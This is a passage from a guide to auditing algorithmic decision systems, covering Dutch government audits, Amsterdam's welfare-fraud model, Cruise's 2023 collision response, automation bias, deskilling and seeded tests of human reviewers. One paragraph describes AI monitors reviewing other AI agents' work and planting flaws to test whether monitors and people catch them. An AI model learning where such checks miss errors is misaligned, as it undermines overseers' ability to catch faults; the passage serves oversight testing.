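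| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main failing |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | No agreed division of duties with the outside organisation running it |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses passport photographs | No agreed division of duties, no way to verify results independently, no assessment of data protection |
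| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide on COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak general IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps award rent allowance | Weak general IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak general IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The three algorithms that passed were used to match traffic fines to number plates, check benefit payments, and decide whether people were medically fit to drive. The last makes automated decisions with serious consequences, so an algorithm can be well managed even when the stakes are high.

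The migration directorate and the identity office had both outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. As a result, the identity office depended on others to know whether its software judged photographs correctly. The Netherlands Court of Audit warned that this could lead to discrimination. It recommended that organisations put agreements about responsibilities in writing and continuously check whether both sides keep to them.

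The same gap could arise at the invented office without anyone being careless. Each organisation could assume that the other checks the model's accuracy on local claims, the supplier because only the office has the results, and the office because only the supplier understands the model. If the share of correct flags then fell from 30% to 20%, neither would notice that caseworkers were getting 1,600 wrong flags a year instead of 1,400.

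An assessor can find gaps in responsibility by asking the supplier and the office using the model, separately, who would notice a fall in accuracy and how soon. If each names the other, neither has taken on the duty. The contract should name a person on each side to be responsible for checking local accuracy, testing updates, passing on complaints, suspending the model and reconstructing old decisions. It should also require the office to send its results to the supplier, which can't correct errors it doesn't know about.

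### Five decisions and the records behind them

Once the map shows who can decide, the assessor can examine their decisions. Most of the important choices fall at five points. For each one, the assessor should ask what options people considered, which test results they saw, who disagreed, what conditions they set and who signed.

| Decision | Evidence to request | Signs of a justification written afterwards |
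|---|---|---|
| Buy | Alternatives, including not buying; the supplier's test results as they stood then; objections from staff; contract terms on updates and exit; the signature | The only comparison of suppliers is later than the contract |
| Launch | Results of a local trial and a pass mark set beforehand; known faults; who wanted to wait; limits on early use; the signature | The pass mark first appears in the report announcing a pass |
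| Change | The reason for it; alternatives; a retest on the same cases; objections; a way to reverse it; the approval | Months of approvals carry the same date |
| Continue after a warning | The warning and when each person received it; test results; options such as a partial pause; who disagreed; a review date; the decision-maker's name | The stated reasons depend on facts that nobody had yet |
| Stop | The results that prompted it; alternatives, such as restricting use; objections; plans for people already affected; the signature | The published reason differs from the messages staff sent that week |

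An assessor can check when a document was written by looking at its version history or finding the first email it was attached to. A memo written after the decision is acceptable if it carries its true date. A missing memo doesn't prove that the decision was bad, because small organisations settle many things in conversation. If two people separately give the same account of what they considered, the assessor can accept it and recommend better records.

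The decision to keep running a system after a warning often leaves the least documentation, because nobody has to sign anything for the system to continue. The assessor may have to start from the warning and ask each recipient what they did next. After its 2022 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with the government's promise to deal with the shortcomings.

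A decision to stop using an algorithm also needs to be justified. The Social Insurance Bank had withdrawn an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, and the auditors noted that this left civil servants with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### Judging a decision by what was knowable

Assessors usually know how a decision turned out, which makes the decision hard to judge fairly. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this problem, known as outcome bias, in five experiments published in 1988. They gave students short descriptions of decisions and their results. In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of the people who have it. Although the students had all the information the physician had, they rated the physician's thinking as better when the operation succeeded than when the patient died.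 Students whom the researchers asked felt that they shouldn't consider outcomes, but they did anyway.

The participants were students reading a few lines about strangers, so the experiments don't measure how strong the bias is in a professional who spends weeks on a file. An assessor has more evidence, but may also have met the people who were harmed.

Assessors can guard against hindsight bias by dividing the work. A colleague removes every record dated after the decision, and the assessor rates the decision from what is left, without knowing the result. If everyone already knows the result, the assessor can at least write down whether the same decision would have drawn criticism had it gone well. A bad outcome can still help assessors choose which decisions to examine, because it may point to a missed warning.

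Assessors should judge a decision by what the decision-maker could reasonably have known, including what colleagues already knew and what an easy check would have uncovered. Judging people only on what they actually knew would reward managers who avoid asking.

Suppose the invented office ran a trial before launch in which caseworkers cleared 27 of 30 wrong flags, or 90%. This result would be extremely unlikely if their true rate were only 45%, so the director had good grounds to launch. A year later, several experienced caseworkers have left, the rate has fallen to 45%, and 770 people wrongly lose payments. These later results don't make the launch a bad decision. But the director could have known that staff leave and that people work more carefully when observed, so an assessor could fairly criticise the director for not planning a recheck.

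### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Any application with a risk score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and documents. According to its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city set four aims in internal documents: to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than caseworkers.

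The city had to choose a measure of bias, and the choice determined which group the model seemed to treat unfairly. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, compared with 13.7% of all Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing to warrant investigation, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch. The city chose the first measure because of the harm a needless investigation does. Others could reasonably have chosen differently, but the city gave a reason that an assessor can examine.

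The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The trial showed that the model was biased against people with a migration background. For example, it wrongly flagged non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western nationals. The city changed how much weight different past cases carried and retrained the model, and the gap by nationality nearly disappeared.

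A live pilot followed in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August, while the City of Amsterdam gave April to July in its public algorithm register and promised to decide afterwards whether the new method was better for residents. The new method proved no better for them. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, and the share that found a problem barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

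Launching the pilot was mostly a good decision, since the city had first tested the model harmlessly, acted on what it found and limited the live test to a few months. However, the city could have recognised two weaknesses at the time. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, so there was an obvious risk that the model would flag too many people. The city also let the model completely replace the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so it could not compare the two side by side, even though one of its aims was to do better than caseworkers.

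The decision to stop is harder to reconstruct. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes mounting political pressure and dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, about a year after the pilot. A council of welfare recipients had also sharply criticised the project. An assessor would want to see the city's reply to the council and find out what officials were considering between the pilot and the end of the project. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of flags, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. Another harmless trial might have been reasonable, but given the city's own aims, continuing to use the model on real applicants would have been unreasonable, whatever part politics played.

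The figures are somewhat uncertain. For privacy reasons, the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned only totals, and it couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Cruise after the collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her. Engineering consultants later concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But the taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

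The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company then told regulators. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff and contractors. It reconstructs the night and the following day almost hour by hour:

- **9:29 p.m.** The collision happens. Within minutes Cruise has a 14-second video that ends before the dragging.
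- **3:45 a.m.** An engineering director posts in the emergency channel that the car appears to have moved with the woman underneath. The channel has 77 employees in it.
- **6:00 a.m.** More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging.
- **6:45 a.m.** Senior leaders discuss it too, and decide not to correct the company's public statement.
- **10:30 and 11:30 a.m.** Staff brief the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They play, or try to play, a full video over a poor connection. Nobody mentions the dragging.
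- **12:40 p.m.** Engineers ask senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they have a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decide against it.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In STPA's terms, the DMV had the power to stop the taxis but lacked the feedback it needed to use that power. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, but the agency in California didn't receive a copy for ten days.

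Outcome bias hardly matters in judging the briefings, because people inside the company already knew the important fact. Notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA record a company lawyer's view that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly". Staff had prepared an answer in case the regulator asked about it. They relied on the video to show the movement, although one spoken sentence would have removed any doubt. Staff also kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately.

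It is less certain what each individual knew. A vice-president who briefed the mayor's office said she had been unaware of the dragging. More than 100 employees opened the incident database, which held photographs of the scene, but nobody could tell from its logs who had looked at them. Assessors should treat other access records with the same care, because a person can open a folder without reading what is in it.

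The decision to keep the fleet running is harder to judge. The two executives thought the data didn't justify grounding it, and the chief executive called the accident an extremely rare event. It was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but that record is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one injury in 200 million miles and one in 900,000. The executives were right that they had little data, but it was too little to show that the event was rare. An assessor would ask whether they had considered running a smaller fleet or shorter hours while engineers worked on the software. Cruise paused driverless operations in late October and recalled 950 of its automated driving systems in November.

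Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Cruise and General Motors had commissioned the report, and the lawyers interviewed no regulators and couldn't determine which video the DMV had seen. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the US Department of Justice had opened its own investigation. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The law firm's timeline is still valuable, but its conclusion about intent deserves much less weight.

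Judged by results alone, Amsterdam also did badly, because it spent hundreds of thousands of euros on a model it never adopted. But its decisions are much easier to defend than Cruise's. The city had written down what success would look like, released its code and documents promptly when reporters asked, and dropped the model when the results fell short. Cruise had a response plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it that night because it took too much manual work. The company's leaders concentrated on correcting news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. Being wrongly blamed may have made it easier for them to see themselves as victims and overlook what regulators needed to hear.

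### Second-guessing managers

Managers can reasonably object to this. They knew the budget, the staff and the deadline, and they have to answer for the results, whereas an assessor arrives later with time to read everything. US courts accept a version of this argument. Under the business judgment rule, they generally don't review the merits of a decision by company directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Too much criticism can also make managers worse at their jobs, if they start writing memos to protect themselves or put off decisions until someone else has to make them.

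The objection holds for decisions on which competent people would disagree. The exact threshold at the benefit office is one such decision, and whether Cruise should have grounded its whole fleet at lunchtime on 3 October may be another. In such cases an assessor should set out the options and the evidence, then leave the choice to the people accountable for it.

Even the courts' rule of deference to directors protects only those who informed themselves. An assessor can therefore check whether the decision-makers read the test results, heard the objections, had the authority to decide and kept to their own conditions, without claiming to know the business better than they do. The argument for deference is also weaker for a public body, because a benefit claimant can't take her claim to another office, whereas shareholders choose to risk their money and can usually sell.

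The director of the invented office renewed the supplier's contract without seeing any complaint figures. Nobody had asked for them, though the complaints desk could have counted the letters in an afternoon. It is enough for the assessor to report these facts without deciding whether the renewal was a mistake.

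## Assessing the people who use and oversee the system

The director of the invented benefit office renewed the supplier's contract on the assumption that caseworkers would catch the model's mistakes. Many laws rest on the same assumption. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. In Green's view, the policies therefore give agencies an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms and front-line workers to blame. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before relying on it.

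An assessor can apply that idea by testing human oversight like any other control. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a caseworker who opens all 40 flags every week and agrees with each one adds nothing, since most of the flags are wrong.

### Five conditions and how to check them

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises an influential account by Sterz and colleagues, in which overseers are effective only if they can intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, are in control of themselves (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. At the benefit office, an assessor can use this account to check whether overseers have the information, skill, time and authority they need, and whether they can disagree without being penalised.

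| Condition | How to check it | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sit beside a caseworker and list each fact she needs to judge a flag | She has to guess what the score reflects |
| Skill | Give her ten old claims with known answers and hide the scores | She can't explain what would make a flag wrong |
| Time | Compare the minutes available per flag in the busiest week with the 30 that a careful review takes | Reviews get shorter as the backlog grows |
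| Authority | Check in the logs whether caseworkers still clear flags when their manager is away | Cleared flags wait for the manager's return |
| No penalty | Compare the appraisals and targets of caseworkers who clear many flags with those of their colleagues | Clearing a flag takes longer but earns no credit towards a target |

The information people have also depends on which cases they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that appointing competent reviewers is not enough if the wrong outputs reach them. The office's caseworkers see 2,000 flagged claims a year and none of the other 38,000, so even excellent caseworkers can't catch fraud that the model missed.

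How much work it takes to disagree with the system also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If clearing a flag requires a written reason and stopping a payment requires one click, the office is encouraging caseworkers to stop payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring people to document a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree.

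Managers can also stop staff from using authority they formally have. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. The rules allowed advisers to override its decisions. However, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adds that the advisers had heavy workloads and little training. An assessor who read only the rules would have concluded that advisers had the final say.

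### The Purolea warning letter

A case from drug manufacturing shows what can happen when someone relies on AI without the skill to check it. In October 2025, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The company told them it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The agency's April 2026 warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), cites the company for failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance.

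The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means establishing that the process reliably produces what it should. When they pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the legal requirement because the AI agent, in the letter's words, "never told you it was required".

Reading the documents more carefully might not have solved this problem, because a reviewer can notice a missing requirement only if she already knows it should be there. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The FDA told Purolea that if it resumed production and used AI for this work, an authorised member of its quality unit would have to review and clear the output. An assessor should also check that this person is competent, for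 instance by asking her to list, without AI, what a complete set of documents contains.

The letter doesn't establish that AI caused Purolea's problems. The inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so it might have overlooked process validation even without AI. The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), but four letters are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

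### Automation bias

Skilled people can also show automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

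The doctors who got flawed AI recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

This trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the good advice the second group received as well as the harm done by bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But it didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice, and an assessor shouldn't accept a training certificate as proof that caseworkers can resist a wrong flag.

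Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These falls are alarming, but the suggestions were simulated, and the readers' decisions didn't affect any patients.

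People can make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game of trust for money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

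The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group decided alone, another got advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. They told participants which kind they had and that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. But participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and the generic AI's advice shifted their choices against women and Italians.

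Participants in a study by Gaudeul and colleagues didn't closely follow either the fair AI or the biased one. Even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the main problem was aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. Some participants overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred. Human oversight therefore failed to remove the biased AI's bias and added some bias to decisions made with the fair AI.

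The researchers later interviewed 13 participants. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. The experiment involved only a few euros per person, so it may not predict behaviour in a real hiring round. But the interviews suggest that an organisation's goals can influence its overseers more than a warning about bias does.

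*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. An assessor therefore has to find out which mistake staff are making before recommending a remedy. Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical would make things worse if they were already ignoring correct flags.

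One way to find out whether an AI system helps or misleads its users is to record their judgement before they see its output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns pathology, describes a measure that counts only cases in which someone abandons a correct first judgement for a wrong AI output. At a benefit office where AI flags claims, an assessor could ask caseworkers to judge a mix of flagged and unflagged claims with the flags hidden, then reveal the flags and let them revise their answers. If a caseworker changes "valid" to "stop" after seeing a flag, the flag has misled her if her first answer was correct and helped her if it was wrong.

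Adding a person doesn't always improve a decision. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI alone outperformed people. Caseworkers with the full file should usually be better than the fraud model at judging a flagged claim, so the office has good reason to keep them. But the experiments mostly measured performance on set tasks and can't show the value of having someone who can halt a system in an emergency.

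### Loss of skill

Overseers may also lose the ability to do the work without AI. The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and the centres used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

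Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This is not proof of lost skill, because the study was observational and conditions at the centres changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for how busy the doctors were.

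In the later period, doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the original 28.4%, though the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, their results with it should have been at least as good as before. Workload or a different mix of patients might explain part of the fall.

Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal.

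An organisation can measure this itself if it starts before launch. The benefit office should ask caseworkers to judge a set of claims without scores and keep the results. It can then repeat the exercise twice a year with new claims of similar difficulty. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends a similar check, along with scheduled practice without the machine. An office that has already used the model for a year can no longer measure a baseline, but it can still compare its caseworkers with staff who have never used the model.

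### Why an override rate is ambiguous

Many organisations have no such results and instead point to their override rate, the share of the system's outputs that people reject, which is easy to calculate from logs. A low rate can mean either that the model is good or that its reviewers are passive, as the next table shows. The table assumes that caseworkers uphold every correct flag, except in the last row.

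| Invented scenario, 2,000 flags a year | Wrong flags | Wrong flags cleared | Override rate | Wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent model, careful caseworkers | 100 | 90 | 4.5% | 10 |
| Current model, passive caseworkers | 1,400 | 90 | 4.5% | 1,310 |
| Current model, hurried caseworkers | 1,400 | 630 | 31.5% | 770 |
| Current model, careful caseworkers | 1,400 | 1,260 | 63% | 140 |
| Current model, caseworkers who clear flags at random | 1,400 | 882 | 63% | 518 |

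The office with the excellent model and the office with the passive caseworkers have the same override rate, but the first wrongly stops ten payments and the second 1,310. A high override rate doesn't guarantee careful review either. Caseworkers who cleared 63% of flags at random would have the same rate as careful ones, but they would also clear 378 correct flags.

According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that officers had stopped thinking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its output. The comparison would expose the passive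 caseworkers in the table, since they override 4.5% of flags when 70% are wrong, but it wouldn't expose the random ones.

Overrides can also be sound when they look like mistakes. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which social workers used an algorithm's risk score to decide which children to investigate. The high-scoring children they chose not to investigate came to about as much harm as the average child in the comparison group, where workers had no score, so the workers had probably noticed something the algorithm missed. An assessor who marked every disagreement as an error would have criticised them unfairly.

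To interpret the rate, someone has to establish the right answer in a sample of cases, including some where the caseworker agreed with the flag. A seeded test does this by using cases whose answers the assessor already knows.

### A seeded test at the benefit office

Suppose an assessor places 60 wrong flags among the invented office's real work over 12 weeks, or five a week. Caseworkers clear 27 of them and would stop payment on the other 33. The catch rate is 27 ÷ 60, or 45%. Because the sample is fairly small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 33% to 58%.

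If caseworkers catch 45% of the 1,400 real wrong flags a year, they miss 770, with a range of roughly 590 to 940 based on the interval. Even the lower figure is more than four times the 140 that careful review would miss, so the office doesn't need a more precise estimate before acting. Halving the width of the interval would take about 240 seeds, which is probably not worth the caseworkers' time.

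The interval accounts only for random sampling variation. If a few caseworkers handle most of the seeds, their habits will dominate the result and the real uncertainty will be greater. The test is also a poor measure of individual performance. A caseworker who catches 5 of 12 seeds could have a true catch rate from about 19% to 68%, so a manager shouldn't discipline anyone on that basis.

The assessor should include some correct flags as well, because someone who cleared everything would catch all 60 wrong ones. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this in a real test of people reviewing AI output. Twelve experts checked scores that an AI system had given to teaching videos, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts caught 44% of 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. They knew that the AI could be wrong,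 but not that anyone had planted errors. The study was small and the task was low-stakes, so the similarity between its 44% and the benefit office's 45% is a coincidence.

Published tests of this kind are scarce even at leading AI companies, where AI monitors do much of the first review of other AI agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and counting those that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers find. It reports that nobody has run or publicly shared a comparable test of the people behind the monitors. If the benefit office ever adds software that filters flags before caseworkers see them, it should use the same approach, because a test with flaws planted only after the filter would not detect errors the filter hides.

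**Unrealistic seeds.** The 45% applies to real work only if the seeds resemble real wrong flags. The result will be too flattering if the assessor invents 60 claims with glaringly out-of-date addresses, and too harsh if the 60 are legal puzzles. The assessor can get more realistic seeds by drawing them at random from past flags that a thorough investigation found to be wrong, then changing the names and dates. Two experienced people should independently confirm each answer. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their original 34 planted errors as invalid. Otherwise, they would have blamed experts for missing errors that weren't clearly errors.

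**Reviewers who know about the test.** Caseworkers who suspect a test will take more care, as they may have done in the trial before launch. Keeping the test completely secret would avoid this, but staff who found out later might stop trusting the assessor. The office can instead tell caseworkers and their union that seeded claims will appear during the year, without saying when or which ones. The assessor can then check whether review times rose during the 12 weeks. If they did, the normal catch rate is probably below 45%.

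**Protecting claimants.** No real person should lose money because of the test. Seeds should use fictional claimants and accounts that can't trigger letters or affect payments. Someone outside the team should keep the list of seeds and remove each one as soon as a caseworker has decided it. The office should add hours to the rota, about two and a half a week if each review takes 30 minutes, so that real claimants don't wait longer. It should exclude seeds from its statistics and from any data it sends to the supplier.

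If caseworkers miss more than half of the seeds, they have almost certainly been stopping valid payments outside the test too. The office has an obligation to the people affected to recheck recent stops immediately instead of waiting for the final report.

Airports have used a version of this method for years. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable intervals, and screeners find out immediately whether they caught each one. According to the EDPS, this keeps screeners attentive and helps them learn.

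Real bombs are so rare that a screener might never see one, and people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. By making targets more common, false threats improve screeners' work as well as measuring it. At the benefit office, 70% of flags are already wrong, so caseworkers get plenty of practice but lack feedback. If the supplier's model became much better, wrong flags would be rare, and regular seeds would be more useful for keeping caseworkers alert.

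Instant feedback suits airports because the false image disappears and the bag moves on. In the benefit office's first test, instant feedback would teach caseworkers to recognise the seeds, so the assessor should wait until the test ends before going through the missed seeds with the team.

### Safety culture

A seeded test can show that caseworkers miss wrong flags, but not why nobody has told the director. To find that out, the assessor has to examine the office's safety culture. A good way to begin is to ask people of different ranks the same factual questions, such as "When did someone last suggest pausing the model, and what happened?" If the director says that staff raise problems all the time and the caseworkers can't remember anyone doing so, the difference is a finding. The assessor should interview people separately, start with the most junior, and include the complaints desk and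 anyone who has recently left.

Anonymous surveys reach people who won't speak in an interview. Questions about events are more useful than questions about attitudes, because almost everyone agrees that safety matters. "In the past six months, have you kept a concern about the model to yourself?" is harder to answer with a stock answer. Someone outside the office should collect the responses and avoid reporting results for very small groups, since five caseworkers on one team can easily identify each other's answers. The response rate also matters, because if 12 of 20 people reply and 10 of them say they feel safe speaking up, the eight who didn't reply may include the most worried.

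The most revealing check may be to find out what happened to the last person who raised a concern. The assessor should get her agreement first, because an inquiry could expose her to more trouble. The assessor can then trace when she raised the concern, who received it and whether anything changed, and compare her next appraisal, her shifts and whether her contract was renewed with her colleagues' records. One case may be unusual, so following the last three or four is better. If nobody can name a concern, either the system has run remarkably well or people have learned to keep quiet, and the seeded test can help show which.

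Some evidence links survey scores to safety. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) compared survey answers from 2,876 workers at 63 US nuclear power sites with measures of each site's performance. Sites whose staff described a stronger safety culture tended to perform better, although the strength of the relationship depended on the measure used and when it was taken.

That study covers almost the whole US industry, but its data can't establish that culture caused the better performance. An embarrassing shutdown may lead a plant's staff to give gloomier answers. Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled studies of workplace injuries in 2010 and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety scores better than the scores predicted later injuries. Nuclear plants also have strict regulators and a long tradition of reporting small faults, which few benefit offices share.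 Managers who know that a survey score will affect their bonus may also coach staff on how to answer.

An assessor can reasonably treat a poor survey score as a reason to look further, but shouldn't treat a good one as evidence of safety. If the invented office's staff gave very positive answers but its caseworkers caught only 27 of 60 seeds, the assessor should trust the seed results over the survey.

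## Testing whether procedures are followed

A manager who learns that caseworkers miss more than half of the planted errors will probably add another check. Suppose the invented benefit office starts requiring a second caseworker to check each flag before payment stops. As with any control, an assessor should ask whether the rule would work if people followed it, and whether they followed it throughout the period.

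The first question is whether the check is well designed. If the second caseworker reviews each claim independently and, like the first, catches 45% of the wrong flags she sees, wrongful stops fall from 770 a year to about 424. But if the screen shows her the first caseworker's decision before she has read the claim, she may simply agree with it. If she then caught only 10%, 693 wrongful stops a year would remain, even if nobody skipped the check. An assessor can spot this weakness by looking at the screen, without opening any files.

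The second question is operating effectiveness, or whether people follow the procedure in practice. If the office has the better design but caseworkers skip the check half the time, about 597 wrongful stops remain. A control can also work in March and lapse in August, when the person who performs it is on leave, so assessors can't judge the whole year from a visit in March.

Organisations sometimes approve a control without finding out whether it works. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (Australian National Audit Office, 2025) describes a cloud platform on which the tax office's data scientists build and run models. The tax office authorised the platform on the basis that staff would confirm its security controls were effective. It began using the platform before they had finished checking, and by June 2024 it had neither completed nor planned the remaining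 checks.

### Evidence from weak to strong

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how much they reveal about what people really do.

| Evidence | What the assessor does at the invented office | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Reads the rule on second checks | Nobody follows it |
| Interview | Asks caseworkers separately how they do the check | They describe the rule, or their best day |
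| Walkthrough of one case | Follows one claim from flag to stopped payment with the people who handled it | The office picked a tidy case |
| Sampled records | Looks for a second name, dated before the stop, in a random sample of files | The second person signed without reading |
| Repeating the step | Has a qualified person redo the check without seeing the original result | The file lacks something the caseworker knew |
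| Observing live work | Sits with the second checkers on an ordinary day | They take more care because someone is watching |

Observation comes last because it can reveal shortcuts that leave no trace in a file. But it covers only the hours the assessor spends watching, so it is poor evidence about the rest of the year. The US standard for auditing companies' financial controls ranks it just above interviews but below inspecting documents and repeating the step. An assessor can observe the check to learn what it involves and use records to establish whether it continued.

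Even a formal written answer can be wrong. In September 2024 the tax office told the auditors that it had no uses of AI beyond those it had listed. The next month it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents. In January 2025 it told the auditors that it was still using commercial software containing AI to extract intelligence from data. The tax office had no central inventory, so whoever gave the first answer may have believed it.

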